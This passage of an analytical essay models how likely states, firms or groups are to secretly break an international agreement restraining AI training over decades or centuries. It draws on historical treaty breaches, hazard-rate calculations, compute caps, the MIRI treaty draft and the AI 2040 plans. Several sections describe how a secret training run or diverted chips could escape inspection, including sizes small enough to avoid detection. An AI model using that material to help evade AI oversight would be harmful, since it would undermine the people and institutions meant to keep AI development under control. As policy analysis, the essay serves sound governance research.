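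Russia faced almost no consequences for the breach. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the main Russian military laboratories. The US State Department was still reporting in the 2020s that Russia had an offensive programme.

CFC-11 is a gas once common in refrigeration and insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Undercover investigators from an environmental group then found foam makers in China who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to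 eastern China.

The breach had gone unnoticed for about five years. The Chinese government, which had not been behind it, raided factories and tightened its controls, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back. Enforcement worked well because the government was willing to stop the breach and because the gas spread to monitoring stations around the world, whereas a secret training run releases nothing that a distant station could measure.

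The defector in the third case was one scientist with a small team. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born in 2018. No treaty forbade this, but Chinese guidelines did, and most scientists in the field considered it far too early. He began recruiting couples in early 2017, and several foreign colleagues knew of the plan or suspected it. The public found out in November 2018, when journalists reported the work just before a conference where He was due to speak. By the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, a third child had been born. China later made such work a specific crime.

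He Jiankui wanted recognition, so his secret would have come out soon even without the journalists. The Soviet state wanted a military advantage and the foam makers wanted to save money, so both had every reason to stay hidden. An AI defector could want either publicity or secrecy. All three breaches were also eventually discovered, and the average delay before discovery must be longer once undiscovered breaches are included.

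### How long enforcers last

Restraint also fails if whoever enforces it disappears. The best survival data are for national constitutions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) covers nearly every written constitution since 1789. Half are gone by about age 18 or 19, and by the same project's estimates only 19% reach 50. Both figures imply that a constitution has a 3% to 4% chance of ending in any given year.

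A state can still be bound by its treaties after it adopts a new constitution. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations under the NPT, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. The figures for constitutions therefore overstate how often an enforcer would fail, but they are a fair guide to how often a political system changes enough for new leaders to reconsider old promises.

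International organisations last longer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, examined more than 500 bodies that governments founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. Assuming they had lasted about 35 years on average by the end of the study, roughly 1% ended each year. New organisations, those with few members and those without a central staff were the most likely to end, often because of an outside shock such as a war. The League of Nations lasted 26 years, and the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, founded in 1815, still exists.

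An organisation can also continue to exist after it has stopped doing its job. Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classed only about half of the international economic organisations it studied as fully active. Close to 40% were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. A zombie inspectorate would be particularly dangerous because states might continue to trust it.

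Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) found that states had withdrawn from fewer than 4% of the multilateral treaties made since 1945. But most treaties cover matters such as postal services or customs forms, where nobody gains much by leaving. Treaties that limit weapons have done worse. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, after 31. In 2025 five European states announced that they were leaving the landmine ban because they feared Russia. The NPT, in force since 1970, is one of the oldest arms control agreements still working. No such agreement has lasted close to the centuries that a long reflection would require.

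### Where AI differs from these cases

A secret bomb programme needs fissile material, which is difficult to make and easy to recognise, whereas training an AI model needs only chips and electricity, which have many legal uses. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is still much easier to notice than a centrifuge plant, since it would keep 80,000 H100s busy for a year. If better methods cut the requirement to 10²⁴ FLOP, 80 H100s could finish the run in the same time, drawing about 110 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket.

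A bigger difference is that a trained model can be copied. When the Soviet Union obtained the American bomb design, it still had to produce the plutonium and build the weapon, which took four years. Anyone who obtains the weights of an unrestrained model has the finished product and can run it the same day on suitable chips. Each new nuclear state has added only itself to the short list of countries with the bomb, whereas one AI defector who published the weights would give the model to everyone with enough hardware, and no later enforcement could reverse that.

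Private gains are also larger for AI than for nuclear weapons, which earn their owners nothing and which only states have built so far. A capable AI model could do profitable work as soon as its training ended, so firms and criminals would have a financial reason to defect. They would be in a similar position to the Chinese foam makers, but with far more money at stake.

For states, the nuclear rate of roughly 0.1% to 2% a year is a reasonable starting point, but it is probably too low. During the period it covers, great powers guaranteed their allies' safety, imposed sanctions and sometimes bombed reactors, and a state that built a bomb gained little except security and prestige. There is no comparable figure for firms and small groups, but gene editing offers a rough illustration. Almost every laboratory behaved well, yet the twins were born only six years after researchers demonstrated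 the CRISPR editing method in 2012. If 1,000 laboratories could have made the same attempt throughout that time, the rate was one breach in 6,000 laboratory-years, or less than 0.02% a year for each laboratory.

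## How the chance of defection adds up over decades and centuries

Even a 0.1% chance of defection per state per year adds up over a long period of restraint, because the chance recurs every year and cheaper training extends it to more actors. A simple model shows how quickly the risk accumulates and what would have to change for it to stop accumulating.

### A constant hazard

If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance that nobody has defected by year T is

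S(T) = e^(−hT)

At 1% a year, that chance is 90% after ten years, 37% after a century and about 0.005% after a millennium. For the total risk to stay below 10%, hT must stay below 0.105:

| Length of restraint | Highest constant hazard for a 10% total risk |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.35% a year |
| 100 years | 0.1% a year |
| 1,000 years | 0.01% a year |
| 10,000 years | 0.001% a year |

If the chance of defection is a constant h per year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 0.7/h years, but the risk is serious long before that. An agreement with a 50% chance of lasting 700 years has a 10% chance of defection by about year 106.

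Bertrand Russell reasoned in much the same way about atomic weapons in a 1945 speech, quoted in the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *vulnerable world hypothesis*. He argued that great wars had to be abolished, because even if they were rare, one would sooner or later destroy the cities.

### A growing number of actors

The hazard for the whole world depends on how many actors could defect, N, and on the yearly chance that each one does, λ. If they act independently and both numbers can change over time,

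S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ N(t) λ(t) dt)

The integral, or summed hazard, is the total of all the yearly hazards. A summed hazard of 0.105 means a 10% chance that someone has defected, 0.69 means a 50% chance, and 3 means a 95% chance.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the version with constant N and λ to estimate how long a civilization survives once many people can end it. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each written at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilization, the median survival time would be 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). But such a plague might also take a lot of money, staff and equipment. If only 2,755 entities were capable of it, the same chance per entity would give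 a median of 251 years. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and the median changes 65-fold depending on who counts as capable. Estimates for AI have the same weakness, since many more people could pay for the computing than could also find the data and engineers.

Suppose five actors can train an unrestrained model when the restraint begins, the number doubles every five years, and each actor has a 0.01% chance of defecting per year.

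| Year | Capable actors | Hazard rate per year | Chance of no defection so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.05% | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2% | 99% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.8% | 95% |
| 30 | 320 | 3.2% | 80% |
| 40 | 1,280 | 13% | 40% |
| 50 | 5,120 | 51% | 2.5% |

For the first 20 years, this agreement would look like a success. But with the doubling, the chance of a defection would reach 50% after 38 years, compared with nearly 1,400 years if the number of actors stayed at five.

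Making each actor more reliable helps surprisingly little. If the chance per actor were ten times lower, even odds of a defection would come less than 17 years later, because the number of actors grows tenfold in that time. A chance ten times higher would bring the date forward by a similar amount. The example's 0.01% is a tenth of the lowest rate the nuclear record suggests for states, and at 0.1% the odds would be even after 22 years.

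Sotos gives a shortcut for such comparisons. If a fixed number of actors would produce a certain total risk after y years, a number growing at a continuous rate r produces it after

ln(1 + ry) / r

years. Growth of only 1% a year shortens a median of 600 years to about 190.

The five-year doubling time is only an illustration. If the cost of training fell 2.5× a year, the budget needed would drop almost a hundredfold in five years, and the number of actors who could pay would probably much more than double. If the cost fell 1.3× a year, the budget would drop less than fourfold over the same period.

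### If the number of actors levels off

Exponential growth cannot continue for long. In the example, capable actors would outnumber the people alive today after about 155 years. The next table shows what happens if the number of actors stops growing earlier and the chance per actor stays at 0.01%.

| Number of capable actors | No defection after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
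|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| Stops at 20 (year 10) | 91% | 83% | 68% | 14% |
| Stops at 80 (year 20) | 75% | 50% | 22% | 0.04% |
| Stops at 320 (year 30) | 42% | 8% | 0.3% | almost none |
| Never stops | 2.5% | almost none | almost none | almost none |

An agreement will probably last a century if the annual chance of defection stops rising early, and almost certainly won't otherwise. A high floor on training costs could stop the rise that early, but the risk would still accumulate at a steady rate.

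Actors also differ in how likely they are to defect, so the total hazard is the sum of the hazards from each group. If 20 states each have a 0.1% chance of defecting per year, they contribute 2% a year. So would 2,000 firms with a 0.001% chance each, or 200,000 small groups with a 0.00001% chance each. Each small group could therefore be ten thousand times less likely to defect than each state, and the small groups together would still add as much to the total hazard.

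### Uncertainty about the hazard

The true rates could easily be ten times higher or lower than any estimate. Averaging the possible rates and putting the result into the formula exaggerates the long-run risk.

Suppose the hazard for the whole world is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% a year. The chance of no defection in a century is 99% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 56%. Calculating it from the average hazard of about 1% would wrongly give 37%. Over a millennium, the overall chance is 45%, while the average hazard would give less than 0.01%. Almost all of that 45% comes from the possibility that the hazard is the lower one.

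A century with no observed defection would also be evidence for the lower rate, raising its probability from 50% to 88%. The expected hazard would fall from 1% to 0.25% a year, although the actual rate would not have changed. This inference is weaker if defectors can hide, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did for years. It also does not help people deciding at the start whether to rely on the agreement, since they face an even chance of the higher rate.

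Known differences between actors in their yearly probability of defecting lower the chance that restraint survives. If 100 actors each have a 1% chance of defecting this year, the chance that none does is 37%, but if one is certain to defect and the other 99 never would, that chance is zero. Uncertainty about a rate that all the actors share raises the chance of survival, as in the 56% example, contrary to Sotos's claim that a spread in the yearly probability always lowers it.

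### Breaches that come together

The model treats actors' decisions as independent, but a war or an economic crisis could push many of them to defect at the same time. If the 100 actors with a 1% chance each all defect together in a crisis that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a year without any defection rises from 37% to 99%. The average number of defections is still one a year. Clustering makes a first breach less likely in any given year, but it leaves few restrained actors to oppose the defectors when a breach happens.

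A breach, or even a rumour of one, can also cause others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

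If each defection leads directly to m more on average, and m is below 1, a chain that starts with one defection contains an average of 1/(1 − m), including the first. This average is two when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the chain can continue until no willing actors remain.

An agreement might survive a single breach if the other parties contained it. Suppose the chance of a first breach is 1% a year. If one breach in five spreads, the chance of a general collapse is 0.2% a year, and the agreement has an 82% chance of lasting a century. If four in five spread, that falls to 45%. If a defector published the weights of an unrestrained model, the breach would almost certainly spread.

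### Attempts that someone stops

Some defectors would be caught before they finished training. If a share s of attempts fail in this way, the hazard becomes

h = N × λ × (1 − s)

When the hazard is constant, stopping attempts is very effective. If inspectors stop 90% of attempts, a hazard of 1% a year becomes 0.1%, and the chance of a century without a successful defection rises from 37% to 90%.

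In the example where the hazard doubles every five years, stopping 90% of attempts delays the point at which a successful defection becomes as likely as not by only about 17 years. Making every actor ten times less likely to try would have the same effect. To keep the hazard constant, inspectors would have to halve the share of attempts that succeed every five years. If one attempt in ten succeeded at the start, only about one in 10,000 could succeed after 50 years, even though each training run would by then need far fewer chips and be harder to find.

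A defector can also try again. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, however. Someone who fails may be watched more closely, while someone who finds a gap in the inspections can use it repeatedly and tell others about it.

### Moore's Law of Mad Science

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* treats this as a tongue-in-cheek reference to Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. But Yudkowsky (2004) had made the point seriously about AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He argued that as computing gets cheaper, people can find a dangerous AI design by blind trial and error, so it takes less brilliance to wipe out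 humanity. He also thought more computing power would not help at all with making an AI safe.

Taken literally, the joke implies that the number of people who qualify would grow very fast. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if the minimum began at 190, about 8 of the world's 8 billion people would qualify. After 15 years the minimum would be 180 and about 390 people would qualify, rising to about 12,000 after 30 years and 250,000 after 45. The number would double roughly every three years, faster than in the earlier example. No IQ test can measure such extreme scores, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the number can grow when the threshold falls slowly.

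The threshold for training an AI model is mostly money, chips and expertise. The measured fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 is one example of such a threshold dropping, but it does not show that people have become more likely to cause a disaster.

Robin Hanson makes that objection to the whole idea in his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had not seen a data series for bombs, germs, aircraft or computer hacking that showed individuals and small groups becoming able to do more damage, though people often warn of this trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were no more lethal per dollar than an AK-47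 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

This is good evidence against a steady law, because if destructive power had been spreading at a regular pace for centuries, the trend should appear in the casualty figures. The comparison per dollar is less reassuring about AI. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build, and likewise anyone who copies a model's weights does not pay what the model cost to train. AI could also replace the support teams, which were among the main obstacles in Sandberg's data.

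### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hazard can also grow suddenly, through a single discovery. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Real bombs turned out to need fissile material, but nobody knew this in advance.

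Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over ten years.

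Bostrom sorts the dangers partly by the motives they require. In his "easy nukes" case, the danger comes from the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Only those who also have the means pose a threat. If 5,000 actors could train an unrestrained model, and they were no more likely than anyone else to belong to the residual, the chance that at least one did would be about 0.5%. The chance would be higher if people with such aims sought out the means.

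In a second kind of case, the technology gives powerful actors an ordinary reason to do something catastrophic, such as striking first in a war. Early defection from an AI agreement fits this case better, because states and firms could defect for profit or military advantage without wanting to destroy anything.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people, the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows whether such a technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A halving is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude,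 the chance of falling in that gap is 5% to 10%.

Bostrom also suggests that after one attack with an easy weapon, the idea would be in everyone's mind and others would be more likely to copy it. A single breach could also raise the hazard in this way.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, disaster is not certain. A vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable, and Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize the world in the meantime: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. In an extreme version of such policing, everyone would wear cameras and microphones that AI systems monitored. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

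Hanson mainly complains that Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of the remedies. Extreme but unlikely scenarios can support less government as well as more, and Hanson thinks existing institutions respond especially badly to extreme scenarios. The complaint is strong when applied to a long reflection, because permanent surveillance would itself be an irreversible step.

The hypothesis is also hard to test. Our survival of every invention so far is little evidence about future ones. If a civilization survived a very dangerous technology, a defender of the hypothesis could say that it must have moved far enough out of the default condition. The lack of a trend that Hanson points to is also weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive without any warning in the earlier data.

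### The unilateralist's curse

Defectors need not be malicious or selfish. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group of people who all want the best for everyone will still act too often if any one of them can act alone, which they call the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have released rabbits into the wild in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected them to do little harm, imported a dozen or two. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

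In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an action to the world. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose agents' errors in judging an action's value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An action with a true value of −1 then looks good to 16% of agents, and with only four agents the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%. The next table gives this chance for worse actions and larger groups.

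| True value of the action | One agent misjudges it | Someone acts, of 5 agents | Of 20 | Of 100 | Of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | almost certain | almost certain |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 90% | almost certain |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 3% | 13% | 74% |

If five agents could each take an action with a value of −3, probably none of them would, but among a thousand agents at least one probably would. In a long reflection, the action could be the early launch of a settlement fleet by people who sincerely believe that delay is a moral disaster. Such people would not belong to the apocalyptic residual, and the threat of punishment might not stop them.

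These are chances per decision, not per year. If every agent judged the question only once, waiting longer would add no risk unless new agents appeared. But agents may reconsider when governments change, founders retire or new arguments circulate. If 20 agents faced an action worth −2 and reconsidered it from scratch every ten years, the chance that nobody acted would be 0.63 in each decade and 0.63^10, or about 1%, over a century. This estimate is too pessimistic, because later judgements would depend partly on earlier ones.

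The model's largest weakness is that it assumes errors are independent. Agents who read the same research and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance that someone wrongly takes an action worth −1 would stay at 16% however many agents there were. For 20 agents, the real chance would lie between 16% and the model's 97%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would make agents more reluctant to act alone. Agents could share evidence, vote or defer to an existing institution. Even without communicating, each could estimate the action's value on the assumption that everyone else had judged it to be bad. In one version of the model, the average action has zero value and the errors in agents' estimates vary as much as the actions' true values. Each of four agents should then act only if its estimate is above 1, rather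 than above 0.

A common objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the original paper, by Bostrom and colleagues, concedes much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They reply that successful dissent may be easier to remember, but add that past societies were often too deferential, so more unilateral action could have done some good. The objection has less force for irreversible projects, because Ellsberg's critics could still argue their case after the leak, whereas nobody could recall a settlement fleet.

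The same arithmetic can also lead to excessive caution. When a project needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic agent can block it, as when one permanent member vetoes a UN Security Council resolution. If ending the restraint period required unanimity, a single government could prolong it long after everyone else had finished reflecting. That could give the others a reason to defect.

### Whether defection is inevitable

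The chance of never having a defection is e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over all future time. Defection is certain only if H grows without bound, and a hazard that falls fast enough has a finite sum even if it never reaches zero. The familiar argument that any yearly chance above zero makes defection certain in the end therefore depends on the hazard staying constant. Sotos reaches the same conclusion about the destruction of civilizations, which are always at risk in his model while anyone is able and at all likely to destroy them. He did not know whether anything short of perfect surveillance could reduce that likelihood to zero.

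| Hazard, starting at 1% a year | No defection after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Falls slowly: 1% ÷ (1 + years/100) | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Falls by 1% each year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls by 2% each year | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| Falls by 5% each year | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the second row, the hazard never stops falling, but defection is still certain eventually because the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit. The sum is finite if the hazard shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. In this table, "by 2%" means that a hazard of 1% becomes 0.98% after a year.

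Limiting the number of actors is therefore not enough. In the example where the number stops at 320 in year 30, the hazard stays at 3.2% a year, and a defection is certain eventually. If the hazard instead fell by 2% a year from then on, the chance of never having a defection would be about 16%, and if it fell by 10% a year, nearly 60%. While the number of actors is still doubling every five years, each actor's chance of a successful defection would have to fall by 13% a year just to keep the total hazard constant.

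The hazard could fall in this way if inspectors improved faster than defectors, or if people came to regard the barred projects with the horror that makes some crimes rare. Older international organisations are less likely to end than new ones, which is mildly encouraging, but part of that pattern is probably selection, since fragile organisations end early and sturdy ones remain.

Defection could also stop being dangerous while remaining possible, if defences became so good that an unrestrained model equal to the best of the starting year could no longer carry out a barred project. Sotos gives reasons to doubt that this would last. Each defence may stop only one kind of attack, so if there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, civilization would be exposed for a million years. People must also deploy a defence everywhere and decide to use it in time.

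Alternatively, each actor might have a limited chance of ever defecting, however long it waited. If 200 states each had a 0.5% chance of ever defecting, the chance that none ever did would be 37%. This assumes that the character of states is stable over centuries, which is hard to believe given how briefly most constitutions last.

The reflection could also end. If the agreement expires after 200 years, only the summed hazard up to then matters, and it has to stay below 0.105. A constant hazard of 0.05% a year would just meet that limit, and so would one that starts at 0.5% a year and falls by 5% annually.

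## What proposed safeguards would change, and for how long

The hazard in any year is the number of capable actors, multiplied by the chance that each one tries to defect and by the share of attempts that nobody stops. Caps on training and limits on research affect how much compute a run requires, and chip controls affect the price of that compute. Inducements affect actors' willingness to defect, and inspections affect the chance that they are stopped. Most of the proposals come from people who want to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) by years or decades. How well the safeguards would work for longer than that has to be worked out separately.

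### A ceiling that falls every year

Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called on governments to shut down the large clusters that train the most capable models and to cap the compute used in any training run. The cap would fall over the years, because better methods get more out of the same compute. Governments would track every graphics processor sold, and the cap would apply to their militaries too.

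A fixed cap loses its force as methods improve. If the best model at the start took 10²⁷ FLOP and the cap were 10²⁴, anyone could legally match that model once methods had improved a thousandfold. Lowering the cap at the catch-up rate prevents this, but the cap soon reaches ordinary machines. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If the cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and shrinks by a factor of g each year, it equals one day's work on one H100 after

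t = ln(10²⁴ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁹)) / ln(g)

years. That is about 9 years at 3× a year, and about 16 years at 1.9×, the estimate for progress at fixed compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | A fixed 10²⁴ cap permits a match for the 10²⁷ FLOP model | A falling cap equals one H100 for a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6 years | 9 years |
| 1.9× | 11 years | 16 years |
| 1.3× | 26 years | 39 years |
| 1.1× | 72 years | 108 years |

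At that point a hobbyist could not legally do a training run larger than the one Karpathy used to match GPT-2 in January 2026, which took three hours on eight H100s. The limit would be this strict because, with the better methods, a run of that size would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today.

The cap would make larger training runs illegal, but it would stop a defector only if inspectors could detect the run. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they can concentrate on large clusters, because a run of that size takes a thousand H100s about a month. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, they would have to monitor every H100 nine years later. A year or two after that, they would also have to monitor home computers, most of which are three to ten times slower than an H100.

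Regulators would also have to guess how fast the cap should fall. If they lowered it by a factor of 3 each year while methods improved 10× a year, a training run at the legal limit after five years would have about 400 times the effective compute they had intended. If methods improved only 1.9× a year, the cap would by then be about ten times stricter than necessary.

### The MIRI agreement and its limits on research

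The most complete draft of a treaty along these lines comes from the nonprofit MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but any further training of them could use at most 10²³ FLOP.

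Any group of chips faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. This limit would be safe at first, because 16 H100s would need about 5,000 years to match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with today's methods. They could do it in one year after training efficiency had improved for 8 years at 3× a year, 13 years at 1.9× or 32 years at 1.3×. The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore have to fall along with the cap on training.

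A technical body would update these numbers. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the body could test new models in secret to decide where to set the thresholds, which would reduce the guesswork about the rate. The body's director could tighten a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Either government could therefore block a lasting reduction and leave in place a cap that grew weaker every year. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of a 15-member council decides instead. An automatic yearly reduction that continued unless the United States and China agreed to stop it would be safer than either rule. The precedents cited for numerical limits, such as the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, offer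 little guidance here because that limit did not have to fall each year to remain effective.

The agreement would also restrict research on methods that greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it, on methods for training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would classify each line of work as controlled (monitored) or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues think the rules are enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research.

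Scher and colleagues give three reasons for limiting research. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, so without such limits, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps that leave no time to adjust. The Transformer, for example, delivered about two years' worth of gains at once, a factor of 7.2 by their source's estimate. Finally, a different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start.

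Forethought objects that methods would improve more slowly than 3× a year under a cap, which would make a ban on research less necessary. In the table above, a rate of 1.9× instead of 3× adds between five and seven years, which matters for a ten-year treaty but very little for a reflection lasting centuries. The other two reasons for a ban also still apply, because a sudden jump or a new kind of AI need not follow the average rate. Limits on research therefore look avoidable for an agreement meant to last a decade, but very hard to do without for one meant to last fifty years.

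Restricting research has serious drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it controversial and normally a bad idea. In the online discussion that followed the release of *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, one commenter wanted stricter rules than MIRI's. Only researchers with a security clearance could learn advanced methods, and leaking them would be a serious crime. The commenter argued that free sharing had produced most of the field's progress, including the Transformer, which Google published, so stopping it would be the most effective way available to slow that progress. A co-author of the scenario replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and developers' claims about safety. This would be especially damaging in a long reflection, whose participants are supposed to decide what to do with the technology.

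Another participant doubted that secrecy would keep the peace. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and someone there discovered an extremely efficient training method, both governments would learn it, and each could use it without the other noticing. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but the two governments would have good reason to fear each other.

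### AI 2040: more chips or a shutdown

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as a call to slow AI research, since nobody can prevent superintelligence but governments can delay it until the world is ready. Plan A, the course the scenario recommends, delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

In Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate nearly all existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035, under a capability limit that they raise together. Meanwhile, they try to slow algorithmic progress and make all AI research public. Plan A favours progress through chips over progress through algorithms because a secret project can copy published methods but not data centres.

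The monitoring looks affordable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, a shutdown in which governments halt the training of stronger models and ban research on algorithms. *AI 2040* predicts that this would slow progress at least tenfold. If the compute needed for a given capability would otherwise fall by a factor of 3 each year, a tenfold slowdown would mean it fell by a factor of about 1.12 each year, and a thousandfold reduction would take 63 years instead of six.

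| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | More, under joint inspection | No larger runs |
| Algorithms | Slower progress, published openly | Research banned |
| A secret project that makes progress | Must chase a moving frontier | Approaches a frontier that stands still |
| Intended length | Until about 2040 | Decades |

Plan A keeps some of the advantage of restraint on use because a cheat falls behind, whereas under Plan S a modest secret project could end up leading the world. But Plan A also involves making large numbers of chips and leaving them where a government could seize them. Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions that the project published the day after the scenario. If the agreement broke down, governments could use all those chips for the research they had been holding back.

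Forethought doubts Plan A for a different reason. It suggests that algorithmic progress may be hardest to slow while compute grows, because bigger runs make it easier to notice improvements that help more at larger scale. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would be about a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, and researchers could hardly miss it.

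Both doubts are reasons to restrict compute instead. Governments would let algorithms improve but limit the supply of computing so heavily that progress slowed anyway. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that this version would probably be easier to enforce, and one person who had worked on the scenario recommended it in the online discussion. The contributor thought this restriction alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. They gave no calculation, and the estimate refers to the arrival of superintelligence, not to the cost of matching an existing model. It is still plausible, because at the rates in the first table, a thousandfold fall in the compute required would take 11 years at 1.9× a year and 26 at 1.3×.

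### What a secret project could do with few chips

The length of Plan A depends heavily on what a government could achieve with chips it had kept out of the agreement. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to develop the most dangerous AI it could, the project calculates that it would be more than a decade away from a decisive advantage. A later comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) if it began preparing a year ahead. The median is equal to about 1.5 million H100s before any allowance for detection.

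In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, or about 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. It progresses slowly mostly because this share leaves little compute for experiments or for running AI researchers.

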